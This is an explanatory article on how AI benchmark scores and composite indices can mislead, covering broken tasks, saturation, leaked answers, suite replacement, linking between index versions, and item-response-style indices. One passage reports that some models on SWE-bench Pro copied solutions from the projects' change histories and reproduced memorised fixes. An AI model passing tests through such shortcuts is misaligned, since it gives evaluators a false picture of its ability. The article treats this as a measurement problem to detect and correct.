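OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited that too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final judgement, found 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

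Models can pass some of the broken tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of the tests were too lax and accepted incomplete solutions, which the engineers named as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. Removing a task with lax tests can lower a score, while removing one with over-strict tests usually raises it. Without results for each task, nobody can tell which effect is larger, or whether the answer is the same for the models that scored 23.3% and 80.3%.

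*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. If 24% are, the highest possible honest score is 76%, which is below the best reported score. The audit suggests that some tasks reward models for having memorised the maintainers' choices, which could explain how a model scored above that limit.

The faults an audit finds also depend on which tasks it covers. The SWE-bench Verified audit covered only tasks that a strong model often failed, where overly strict tests are concentrated. An audit of failures will miss tests that are too lax, because models pass them. Removing only the faults found this way raises scores. Reviewing a random sample of all the tasks, without knowing which models passed, would avoid this bias, but would mean reviewing many tasks that have no faults.

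### Saturation

The case for dropping a saturated benchmark is that it no longer separates the best models but still takes up part of the nominal weight in the composite score. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, mostly tests of AI agents that use tools over many steps. The best models scored above 90% on 13 of them.

Leaving a saturated benchmark out of future comparisons loses little information about the frontier, but deleting it from the whole series also removes the real progress it usually recorded before it saturated. In the invented example, A, B and C produced 31% of the total gain in the first year and 11% in the second, so deleting them from both years increases the speed-up from 24% to 59%. Deleting saturated benchmarks from the whole series therefore tends to make progress appear to accelerate. An analyst can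 avoid this by keeping each benchmark for the years in which it still distinguished between models, although the series then has to be joined where the suite changes.

A fixed threshold such as 90% can also miss saturation, because faulty tasks lower the highest score a model can reach. SWE-bench Verified may have been close to its practical maximum at 80.9%. When Shi and colleagues looked for difficult tasks across more than 30 benchmarks, human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. On four tasks from the GAIA2 benchmark, for example, the checking program waited for simulated events that never happened, so every attempt timed out.

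They responded to saturation by building a harder set from what remained. They started with 6,627 tasks and kept the 1,311 on which three leading models succeeded in at most 6 of 18 attempts. After audits by an AI model and by people, followed by repairs, 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks were left. The best system tested on the final set, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, solved 28.0%.

The filtered set is useful for comparing future agents, but a trend that starts from the three filtering models would begin too low. Some of their failures were bad luck and would not recur on a second attempt. The filter also favored tasks that exposed those models' particular weaknesses, which a newer model may not share. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the filtering models and was later scored on the 82 tasks, so its result probably understates its ability relative to models that had no part in the filtering.

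Leaving out benchmarks can considerably change the measured pace of progress, but it changes the ranking of models much less. Shi and colleagues picked 12 of the 54 benchmarks and found that each of the other 42 ranked the models much like at least one of the 12, with a rank correlation of 0.7 or higher. Dropping those 42 would therefore change the ranking little.

### Gains specific to one benchmark

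Sometimes a score rises because developers, deliberately or not, have found something that helps on one test and hardly anywhere else. Processor makers have dealt with this for decades. SPEC, an industry body, publishes suites of programs that measure processor speed, and manufacturers report how fast their machines run them. The results depend on both the hardware and the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the processor.

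*A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (Preshing, 2012) examines how fast single processor cores had been improving, using 5,052 results for 715 processor models spanning 17 years. Many recent results relied on compilers that automatically split a program's work across several cores. This greatly speeds up a few of the test programs, such as libquantum, without making a single core any faster. SPEC allowed the practice as long as manufacturers disclosed it.

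One inflated program can noticeably raise a composite score. SPEC scores are geometric means, so a tenfold speed-up on one program in a set of 12 raises the score by 21%. Preshing identified the six test programs that seemed to benefit most from the technique, left them out for all processors, and took the geometric mean of the rest. Discarding every result that used the technique would have left him with none for Intel's Core i3, i5 and i7 processors.

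Mainstream processors became 4.6 times faster in the eight years from 2004, or 21% a year, according to a trend line that Preshing drew by eye. In the previous eight years, they had become 28 times faster, or about 52% a year. Putting back the six programs he had left out raised most results in the newest suite by up to 25%. Preshing found that this hardly affected his conclusions, because the factors he used to convert older suites' results to the newest suite's scale rose too.

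The conclusion would hold even if the whole 25% had been a false gain that built up during the eight years after 2004. Growth would then have appeared to be 24% a year instead of 21%, which is still less than half the earlier rate. An inflated component that lifts all results by a similar amount raises the level of a series, but it changes the slope only while the trick is spreading.

Training on a benchmark's answers can inflate a model's score. To look for leaks in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for 15 rounds per task, trying to draw out details they shouldn't have known. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or exact wording for some of the tasks. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure during training. The test supports the claim that tasks leaked, but it doesn't show how many points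 the leaks added or how that number changed from one model to the next.

SWE-bench Pro had a different leak. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. An evaluator can fix that by hiding the histories and rerunning the test. Answers that models learned in training are harder to remove, so excluding the benchmark may be the only practical option. The exclusion should cover every model from the time when the leak could have affected scores, not just those with suspiciously high scores.

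### Choosing what to leave out after seeing the results

All four reasons for leaving out a benchmark are easy to find when someone looks for them. Analysts are more likely to audit a benchmark that jumped by 30 points than one that rose by the usual amount. If they then drop the benchmarks that moved most, they remove real progress along with the errors, and the trend becomes smoother even if it isn't more accurate.

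A rough calculation shows how much real progress could be lost. If both the true gains and the noise follow bell curves, the share of an unusually large gain that would remain on a second measurement is, on average,

(variance of observed gains − variance of noise) / variance of observed gains

In the second year of the invented example, the gains on the eight benchmarks have a variance of about 83. If single runs again have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, noise contributes 4.5 to that variance, and the other 95% reflects real differences between the gains. Benchmark G rose 18 points more than the average benchmark, and about 17 of those points would remain if someone ran the test again, so it would be a mistake to exclude G as noise. Leaked answers could still justify excluding it, since their effect would also persist in a repeat run, but that would require evidence other than the size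 of the jump.

Selective omission is also hard for readers to detect. *Benchmarking Crimes* (2018), a survey of computer security papers, found some that reported tests of small, isolated operations but left out tests of whole applications, which are a better measure of real performance. Readers cannot tell how much the omission made the results look better, because the missing numbers were never published.

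The remedy is to set the exclusion rules before the results come in. A rule for noise could exclude benchmarks whose scores vary by more than a set amount between repeated runs of the same model. A rule for faults could require auditing a random sample of tasks and rescoring all models. A rule for saturation could stop counting a benchmark from the date its best score passes a set share of the achievable maximum, while keeping its earlier scores. A rule for leaks could test whether models do much worse on new tasks of the same kind. None of these rules depends on how much a benchmark has contributed to the trend.

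An exclusion rule written today protects only later results, because its author already knows which exclusions would change the existing trend. The rule also can't anticipate every problem. For example, probably nobody wrote a rule about change histories before models began copying from them. Evaluators therefore need to be able to make exceptions, as long as they record the date and evidence for each one.

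An exclusion fixed in advance can still be a bad one. The rule of leaving food and energy out of inflation measures is known beforehand, yet it worsened the forecasts in Bryan and Cecchetti's main test.

For both reasons, evaluators should publish the trend with and without the excluded benchmarks. Preshing did something close to this. He chose six programs to exclude after looking at the data, but he chose them for a known technical reason, released the code that identified them, and showed that putting them back made little difference.

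Results for individual tasks would let outsiders make the same check for AI benchmarks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that a benchmark's total score is not enough to tell whether a rise came from greater ability, saturation or leaked answers. Its dataset contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Publishing questions in full can cause leaks, but a table showing which models passed which numbered tasks would be enough to recompute a trend with any set of tasks excluded, without revealing the questions.

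## What happens when the benchmarks in a suite are replaced

If a suite only removes benchmarks, it eventually has too few left, so its designer also has to add new ones. The new benchmarks are usually harder than the ones they replace, which lowers every model's score. The best published score can therefore fall even as models improve.

Suppose the designer in the invented example retires A and B, which the Late model has nearly mastered, and adds two harder benchmarks, I and J. The Middle model scores 6% on I and 4% on J, and the Late model scores 20% on I and 12% on J.

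| Model | Mean on the old suite (A to H) | Mean on the new suite (C to J) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 55.8 | 33.6 |
| Late | 67.9 | 48.0 |

If the suite changes between the two releases, the published scores are 55.8 for Middle and 48.0 for Late. Late scores higher than Middle on all ten benchmarks, but its published score is 7.8 points lower, which makes it look less capable.

### The Artificial Analysis index in 2026

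The Intelligence Index went through several such changes in one year. The table combines Artificial Analysis's published version history with the best scores reported around each change.

| Version | Date (2026) | Added | Removed | Best score before | Best score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | 73 | about 50 |
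| 4.1 | 16 June | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Bench Banking | Earlier versions of those three, IFBench | 65 | 60 |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | New grading models, corrected τ³-Bench tasks | – | 61 | 63 |
| 4.2 | 4 September | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | 63 in August | – |
| 4.3 | September | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Bench Banking | – | 53 |
| 5.0 | 28 October | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | 53 in September | 58 |

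VentureBeat reports that the top models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index fell from 73 to 50 or below in January, while *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* shows OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 51. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* and 60 a week later on version 4.1. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 at its release, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, and 63 after the August update.

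A chart of these headline scores would show the frontier falling from 73 to 58 in ten months, although the best score on version 4.0 rose from 51 to 64.9 between January and June. The move from 53 to 58 in the autumn compares different models as well as different suites. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3, and IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that the newer Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on version 5.0.

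When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 of its index, it said it had held back updates to keep the index stable through several major model launches, but that the frontier was now moving too fast to wait for version 5. It also released smaller patches between the larger changes, and its *All evaluations* already lists version 5.0.2.

### What a new version does to unchanged models

Comparing the same models' scores before and after the switch shows the effect of a new suite most clearly. There are seven such pairs for version 4.1. Six of the old scores come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the leaderboard from 7 June, and the seventh, for Fable 5, comes from The Decoder. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the new scores nine days after that copy.

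| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | −4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | −11.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −10.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | −11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −7.5 |

The copy doesn't state each model's reasoning setting, so some pairs may not match exactly, and the new scores are whole numbers. Even so, all seven scores clearly fell, by 8.1 points on average. This shared drop isn't evidence about the models' capability.

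The new version also spread the scores further apart. The gap between the best and worst of the seven models grew from 13.4 points to 18, and Opus 4.8's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 4.2 points to 10. Artificial Analysis wanted harder tasks that separate the leading models better, so the wider spread suggests that the update worked. But it also complicates measuring progress, because an improvement of the same size may now add more points to a model's score than it did in May.

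Some models also changed places. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 2.3 points behind MiMo-V2.5-Pro to 2 points ahead. Lowering all scores equally or stretching the gaps between them proportionally cannot reverse the order of two models, so this change probably comes from what the new suite measures.

Scores can also shift when a benchmark is revised but keeps its name. GDPval-AA has models produce documents, slides and spreadsheets of the kind that professionals make, and judge models compare the results. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 42 Elo points on the first version (1932 to 1890) and by 180 on the second (1818 to 1638). Artificial Analysis had reset the scale so that human experts score 1000, but that shifts both ratings equally. The wider gap must come from other parts of the upgrade, which included new judges and a higher limit on the number of steps. By the standard Elo formula, Fable 5's expected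 share of wins against Opus 4.8 rose from 56% to 74%.

Changing only the grading had a much smaller effect in August. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that mark three of the benchmarks and corrected the marking of a fourth. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. According to VentureBeat, Artificial Analysis puts the index's 95% confidence interval at less than ±1%. However, it estimated that interval from repeated runs, which do not reveal errors that every run shares.

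### From exam questions to long tasks

Artificial Analysis introduced version 3.0 in September 2025 with ten benchmarks. Most consisted of self-contained questions, such as multiple-choice exams, competition mathematics and short programming problems. Only two, Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom (a customer service simulation), were agentic, meaning that the model works through a task over many steps using tools.

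Agentic tasks made up 50% of the published weights in version 4.1, 40% in versions 4.2 and 4.3, and 60% in version 5.0. None of the ten benchmarks from version 3.0 is still in the suite in its original form, though Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam have successors there. Most of the index's subject matter changed over those fourteen months, while its name stayed the same.

Artificial Analysis was also trying to make the index harder to game. Benchmarks with private questions or answers made up 18% of the weight in version 4.1 and 40% in version 4.2. Most of that increase came from the new AA-Briefcase benchmark, and the rest from giving more weight to private benchmarks already in the suite. The share rose to 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5.0.

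IT之家 reports that the gap between the best model and the strongest open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12 under version 5.0. That open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released. The best models with released weights were 26 points behind the leader. IT之家 concludes that private questions had removed points that developers gained by optimising for public ones.

Version 5.0 evidently stretched the scale again, which explains part of the widening. The difference between Claude Sonnet 5.5's lowest and highest effort settings also grew, from 20 points to 29, and the difference for GPT-6.1 Sol doubled to 20. Leaked questions are an unlikely cause of this growth, because both settings of a model have the same training. A stretch of that size would turn a 3-point gap into one of 4 to 6 points, but the gap grew to 12. The rest of the widening could come from leaked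 questions, weaker performance on long tasks, or both. The totals alone cannot separate these explanations, because version 5.0 increased the share of private tests and the share of agentic tasks at the same time.

In June 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, replaced all six benchmarks on its Open LLM Leaderboard with harder ones, and some models moved 59 places. The leaderboard covered thousands of models, many of them close variants, so 59 places may correspond to a fairly small difference in score. Because the old and new suites had no benchmarks in common, it was impossible to tell from the totals alone how much of a model's move came from the change in difficulty and how much from the change in subject matter.

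### How long a benchmark lasts

The dates in the version history show how long benchmarks stayed in the Intelligence Index.

| Benchmark | Entered | Left | Time in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | August 2025 | October 2026 | nearly 15 months |
| IFBench (following instructions) | August 2025 | June 2026 | 10 months |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | September 2025 | June 2026 | 9 months |
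| τ²-Bench Telecom | September 2025 | June 2026 | 9 months |
| AIME 2025 | August 2025 | January 2026 | 5 months |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | June 2026 | September 2026 | under 3 months |
| τ³-Bench Banking | June 2026 | September 2026 | under 3 months |

These times don't measure how long a benchmark stays useful. Artificial Analysis removed IFBench and GPQA Diamond because they were saturated, but one reason it gave for replacing τ³-Bench Banking with AutomationBench-AA was a wider choice of business software. The table also omits benchmarks still in the suite, which makes typical stays look shorter than they are.

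When new models come out every few months, a benchmark that stays in a suite for only one summer captures perhaps one or two advances at the frontier. A trend over several years then depends mostly on how scores from successive versions of the suite are linked.

### Linking two versions

Linking converts scores from one version of a suite to the scale of another by means of models that have scores on both. In its simplest form it takes three steps:

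1. Pick one or more models with scores on both suites.
2. Work out how their old scores relate to their new ones.
3. Apply the same relation to newer models, which have only new scores.

In the invented example, the Middle model scores 55.8 on the old suite and 33.6 on the new one, a difference of 22.1 points. Adding that difference to Late's new score gives 48.0 + 22.1 = 70.1 on the old scale. The relation between the suites could also be a ratio. Middle's old score is 1.66 times its new one, and multiplying Late's 48.0 by that ratio gives 79.6.

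| Method | Late on the old scale | Gain in year 2 | Year 2 compared with year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old suite, measured directly | 67.9 | 12.1 | 24% faster |
| Link by difference | 70.1 | 14.4 | 47% faster |
| Link by ratio | 79.6 | 23.8 | 144% faster |

Both links correctly place Late above Middle, but they disagree widely about how far above. One linking model is not enough to show which link is better, because any number of lines pass through a single point, so it helps to add a second. If the Early model scored 2% and 1% on the new benchmarks, its mean would be 24.3 on the new suite, compared with 46.0 on the old one. Between Early and Middle, the old score would then rise by 1.04 points for every point on the new scale, which is close to the 1.00 that a link by difference assumes and far from the 1.66 of a link by ratio. A line through both models puts Late at 70.7 on the old scale.

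Ratios suit quantities with a true zero and no maximum. Preshing could link three generations of processor tests by multiplying by conversion factors because a processor that is twice as fast takes half the time. A score of zero on a benchmark suite means only that its tasks were too hard for the model, and harder tasks raise the level of ability needed to score above zero. Using a ratio to link the old and new suites treats this shift as if it had stretched the whole scale.

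Linking by difference still puts Late 2.3 points higher than the old suite does. This isn't strictly an error, because the new suite shows progress that the old one had little room to show. Late could gain only 1 point on A and 3 on B, but it gained 14 on I and 8 on J. Designers who replace saturated benchmarks want this effect, but it also makes a linked series more sensitive to progress in the second year than in the first.

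#### Choosing the linking models

With real scores, the choice of linking model can matter as much as the choice of formula. Claude Opus 5 came out after version 4.0 had ended and scored 61 on version 4.1. Fable 5 lost 4.9 points in the change between versions, so using it as the link gives Claude Opus 5 an equivalent score of 65.9 on the older scale. Using MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which lost 11.8 points, gives 72.8.

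A straight line through all seven pairs takes the stretching into account:

version 4.0 score = 26.7 + 0.63 × version 4.1 score

The line puts Opus 5 at 64.8, slightly below Fable 5's actual score of 64.9, although Opus 5 beat Fable 5 by a point on version 4.1. The standard deviation of the line's errors on the seven known scores is about 1.6 points, and its error for DeepSeek V4 Pro is 2.7. The conversion therefore can't reliably preserve a one-point difference between two models.

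For a frontier trend, the best linking models are those close to the frontier. The three strongest models in the table lost between 4.9 and 5.4 points, and using their average loss gives Opus 5 a score of 66.2. Weaker models are better for converting the scores of other weak models. Converting scores at both ends of the scale requires a line or a curve, and enough models to fit it.

### Chains of links

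When a suite changes several times, each link has to start from the result of the one before. Converting a score from version 4.3 to the scale of version 3.0 takes at least three links with the models available here:

- Opus 5 scored 51 on version 4.3 and 61 on version 4.1, a difference of 10 points.
- Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 and 64.9 on version 4.0, a difference of 4.9.
- GPT-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.0. Its score on version 3.0 was 73, according to Aigazine, a difference of 22.

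Adding these to the 53 points that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored on version 4.3 gives 89.9. By this measure, the frontier rose by about 17 points from GPT-5.2 onwards, while the published headline score fell by 20. This is equivalent to adding up the gains within each version and ignoring the jumps between versions.

The result depends heavily on how the links are made. The table below shows the same calculation with ratios, and with MiMo-V2.5-Pro instead of Fable 5 for the middle link.

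| Middle link | Adding differences | Multiplying by ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90 | 98 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 97 | 116 |

Scores on version 3.0 could not exceed 100, so 116 is impossible. MiMo-V2.5-Pro is a poor choice of link for frontier models. Even without it, the remaining figures differ by 7 to 8 points, nearly half of the 17-point gain the chain is meant to measure.

Random errors in a chain partly cancel out. If each link has an independent error with standard deviation σ, a chain of *m* links has a standard deviation of

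σ × √*m*

If each link has an error of 1.6 points, four links would produce an error of 3.2 points. Using more linking models reduces the error of each link, as long as the models' errors are independent.

Errors in the same direction add up without cancelling. Each replacement in a suite like the invented one makes the scale more responsive, and if each raised the linked score by another 2.3 points relative to the previous suite, four replacements would raise it by about 9 points. With ratios, the errors multiply, so four links that are each 5% too high make the score 22% too high.

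An evaluator can check a chain by running an early model on the latest suite. Running GPT-5.2 on version 4.3, for example, would give one direct link to compare with the chain's three, and the difference between the two results would show how far the chain had drifted. The direct link can also be unreliable, because the older model may score close to zero on the newest tasks, where its result depends mostly on luck.

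### What a link cannot restore

Exam boards use similar methods when they change a test's questions from year to year. They can do so because they write the new questions to the same specification. A linked score then indicates how a candidate would have done on last year's paper.

When new benchmarks change what a suite measures, there is no good way to convert new scores to the old scale. MiniMax M3 was 3.2 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro on version 4.0, but both score 44 on version 4.1. Any conversion rule, whether it uses a difference, a ratio or a curve, gives models with the same new score the same old score, so it must be wrong by at least 1.6 points for at least one of these two. Fitting the rule to more models scored on both versions would improve the average conversion but would not remove this error.

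Linked scores become harder to interpret as the old and new suites differ more in content. If a developer doubled a model's success rate on week-long office projects but left its exam results unchanged, only a suite of office projects would show progress. Linking that suite to an earlier suite of exams would convert the progress into points on the exam scale, even though the model would do no better on any exam.

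The measured pace of progress also depends on which kinds of task gain weight in the new suite. If models are improving faster at agentic work than at answering exam questions, moving weight to agentic tasks will make progress appear to accelerate, even if neither skill is improving faster than before. An evaluator can test for this by publishing separate linked trends for each category. Without these, a change of slope right after a change of suite is weak evidence that the pace of progress has changed.

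Replacing a small part of a benchmark suite can substantially change the measured gap between two models. When Artificial Analysis moved from version 4.2 to version 4.3, it replaced benchmarks that carried 15% of the weight, and GPT-6 Astra's lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, grew from 4 points to 6. Astra scored 59.1% on the new Terminal-Bench and Sol scored 39.9%, a difference that accounts for 1.9 points of the new lead. Both leads are rounded, so the true change could be smaller or larger than 2 points.

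### Suites designed for renewal

An alternative is to decide in advance how a suite will add new benchmarks. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (January 2025) builds several indices of machine-learning progress, with equal or activity-based weights and with suites that expand or are renewed.

In the invented example, an expanding suite would keep A and B when I and J arrive. On all ten benchmarks, Middle averages 45.6 and Late 57.5, a gain of 11.9 points. A renewing suite, which drops A and B, shows a gain of 14.4. The expanding suite keeps all its evidence, but saturated benchmarks make up a growing share of it, so the same improvement on the others moves the average less each year. A renewing suite stays responsive to improvement, but it needs more joins, and what it measures changes over time.

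Weighting benchmarks by research activity probably also shifts the score towards newer ones, because researchers tend to work on benchmarks where they can still make gains. Equal weights don't follow researchers' changing interests, but they count an abandoned test as much as a widely used one. Comparing the trends from all these versions is more informative than choosing one, since saturated benchmarks are probably the cause of a slowdown that appears only in the expanding suite.

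An independent analyst tried a different approach in 2026, replaying four versions of the Artificial Analysis index from archived leaderboards. The method keeps the scores of existing models fixed and sets each new benchmark's difficulty based on how those models perform on it, so adding a hard test doesn't make every model look worse. The work is unreviewed and its code is unpublished.

The analyst reports that adding benchmarks left old scores unchanged, but the method guarantees this, so it is not evidence of accuracy. A better test was to score unchanged models again on a new suite, and the results stayed within 1% of the originals. The same version change had moved the published index scores by about 30% on average. The close agreement is impressive if it holds up, but it mainly shows that the scale did not shift, and doesn't establish whether the scale measured the right thing before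 or after the change.

The replay also included forecasts of when benchmarks would saturate, meaning when the best models should score above 90%. According to these forecasts, τ³-Bench Banking and SciCode, a test of scientific programming, would remain useful past 2028. Artificial Analysis dropped the first in September 2026 and the second in October. The forecasts may have been right about saturation, but a suite can change for other reasons, and an analyst who plans around saturation dates will miss those changes.

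### Keeping the old models in view

Every form of linking requires testing some models on both suites, which costs money. The Decoder reports that a full run of version 4.0 cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 for Opus 4.8. Models can also become unavailable. When version 4.1 launched in June, Fable 5 ranked first, but nobody could use the model.

Few older models had scores on version 5.0 soon after its launch. Raschka, who adds index scores to a gallery of model architectures, found official totals for 15 of the 87 models that had a page on the Artificial Analysis site on 2 November 2026. He keeps the scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields and records the date of each snapshot. If a model has no new score, he marks the score as missing instead of filling in the old one. This takes almost no effort and prevents the basic mistake of plotting scores from different suites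 on one axis.

Globaia, which runs a public dashboard on the AI race, stopped using the Intelligence Index in November 2026 because version 5 re-scored only the newest models and so no longer covered the period since 2023. It switched to the ECI, which fits all the scores together and so doesn't need a chain of separate links.

Artificial Analysis similarly launched a Progress Index alongside version 5.0 to compare models released since November 2022, and based the design on the ECI, according to IT之家. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now uses that index to chart progress over time, while the Intelligence Index remains the main measure for comparing current models.

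## Indices that estimate an underlying ability

A latent-variable index such as the ECI fits all the scores together. This avoids converting scores from one suite to the next in a chain, where errors build up. The index can compare two models that were run on different tests, as long as other models' scores connect those tests.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the idea to item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different exams. Suppose Anna scores 70% on one exam and Ben scores 60% on another, and students who sat both averaged 75% on Anna's exam and 55% on Ben's. Ben is probably the better student despite his lower score, because he beat their average and Anna fell below it. Item response theory applies this reasoning to all the students and questions at once. It gives each student an ability and each question, or "item", a difficulty, and finds the values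 that best explain which questions each student answered correctly.

The ECI treats AI models as the pupils and whole benchmarks as the questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, explains that the index uses whole benchmarks because models' answers to individual questions are unavailable for many of them, while average scores are easy to find. Using average scores lets the index cover many more benchmarks and a longer period.

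### The curve behind each score

The ECI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope α sets how quickly the expected score rises as ability passes the difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

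Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, which has models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
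| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from solving the formula for ability:

*C* = *D* + ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) / α

where *s* is the expected score. The logarithm is 1.39 at a score of 80% and −1.39 at 20%, so the distance between the two is 2.77/α. That gives 34.7 points for WeirdML and 13.2 for ARC-AGI.

The slope reflects how much a benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, models fail nearly all of them until they reach the necessary ability, and then soon solve nearly all of them. A benchmark with both easy and hard tasks has a shallower slope, so it takes longer to saturate but separates similar models less sharply.

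The S-curve runs from 0 to 100%, but scores on real benchmarks don't always span that range. If faulty tasks limit scores to 84%, as they may have on SWE-bench Verified, an uncorrected fit will underestimate the strongest models' ability or overestimate the benchmark's difficulty.

### How the data determine the weights

In the ECI, a benchmark's influence on a model's score depends on the benchmark's slope, its noise and how close its difficulty is to the model's ability. The benchmarks have no assigned nominal weights.

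The current method estimates a noise level σ for each benchmark. This is the standard deviation of scores around the curve when the expected score μ is 50%. The noise shrinks towards either end of the scale:

standard deviation = 2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

Dividing this by the steepness of the curve, αμ(1 − μ), shows roughly how precisely one score measures a model's ability:

error in ability ≈ 2σ / (α√(μ(1 − μ)))

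Suppose that WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a noise level of 5 percentage points. For a model with an ability of 145.4, an ability estimate from WeirdML would have an error of 2.5 ECI points, and one from ARC-AGI an error of 1.0. Statisticians weight such estimates by one over their squared error, so ARC-AGI would get 87% of the weight in an index of the two. A model at 165 would be expected to score 83% on WeirdML and 98% on ARC-AGI. Both errors would then be between 3 and 4 points, and ARC-AGI would lose its advantage.

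The effective weight of a benchmark therefore differs from model to model. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, results on harder benchmarks are more informative about general capability. That is true for strong models, but a weak model scores close to zero on all the hard benchmarks, so easier ones measure its ability better.

The choice of benchmarks still affects the weights. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that splitting a benchmark in half and entering both halves would roughly double its weight without adding any questions. A skill tested by several benchmarks also counts more than once, as it does in a plain average.

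#### The invented scores again

Fitting this curve to the 24 invented scores means choosing the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared differences between actual and expected scores. The fitted abilities show progress in the second year about as fast as in the first, or about a tenth slower without benchmark G. Leaving out G changes the result for the plain mean much more, from 24% faster to 8% slower.

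The fit depends less on G because a steep slope for that benchmark accounts for most of its jump. The fitted scores for the three models on G are about 2%, 11% and 40%, close to the actual 5%, 10% and 40%. A steep slope is reasonable if G's tasks are all about equally hard. But if the Late model had made a real leap in the skill that G measures, the index would show little of it.

### Two ways of fitting the index

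*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests and others from outside sources, which often used different harnesses for different models.

The fitting program started with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them to minimise the sum of the squared errors plus a small penalty on large values. The scores alone can't determine a unique answer, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

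The current method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of one best value.

| | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Current method |
|---|---|---|
| Result | One best-fitting ability per model | An average ability and a 90% interval |
| Noise | The same error counts equally on every benchmark | Estimated separately for each benchmark |
| Models included | Those with scores on at least four benchmarks | Those with at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 |
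| Fixed points | WinoGrande's difficulty and slope | Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 |

Estimating each benchmark's noise reduces the influence of unreliable benchmarks. Suppose a model is expected to score 50% on two benchmarks but scores 40% on both, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points on the first and 10 points on the second. Least squares weights both shortfalls equally. Under the current method, the shortfall is two standard deviations on the first benchmark but only one on the second, so the second lowers the model's estimated ability less.

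The rule about scores between 0.1 and 0.9 excludes models that failed or mastered nearly every test they took. Models that qualify keep their extreme scores, except that the program changes scores of exactly 0 and 1 to 0.001 and 0.999 because its noise distribution cannot produce exact zeros or ones.

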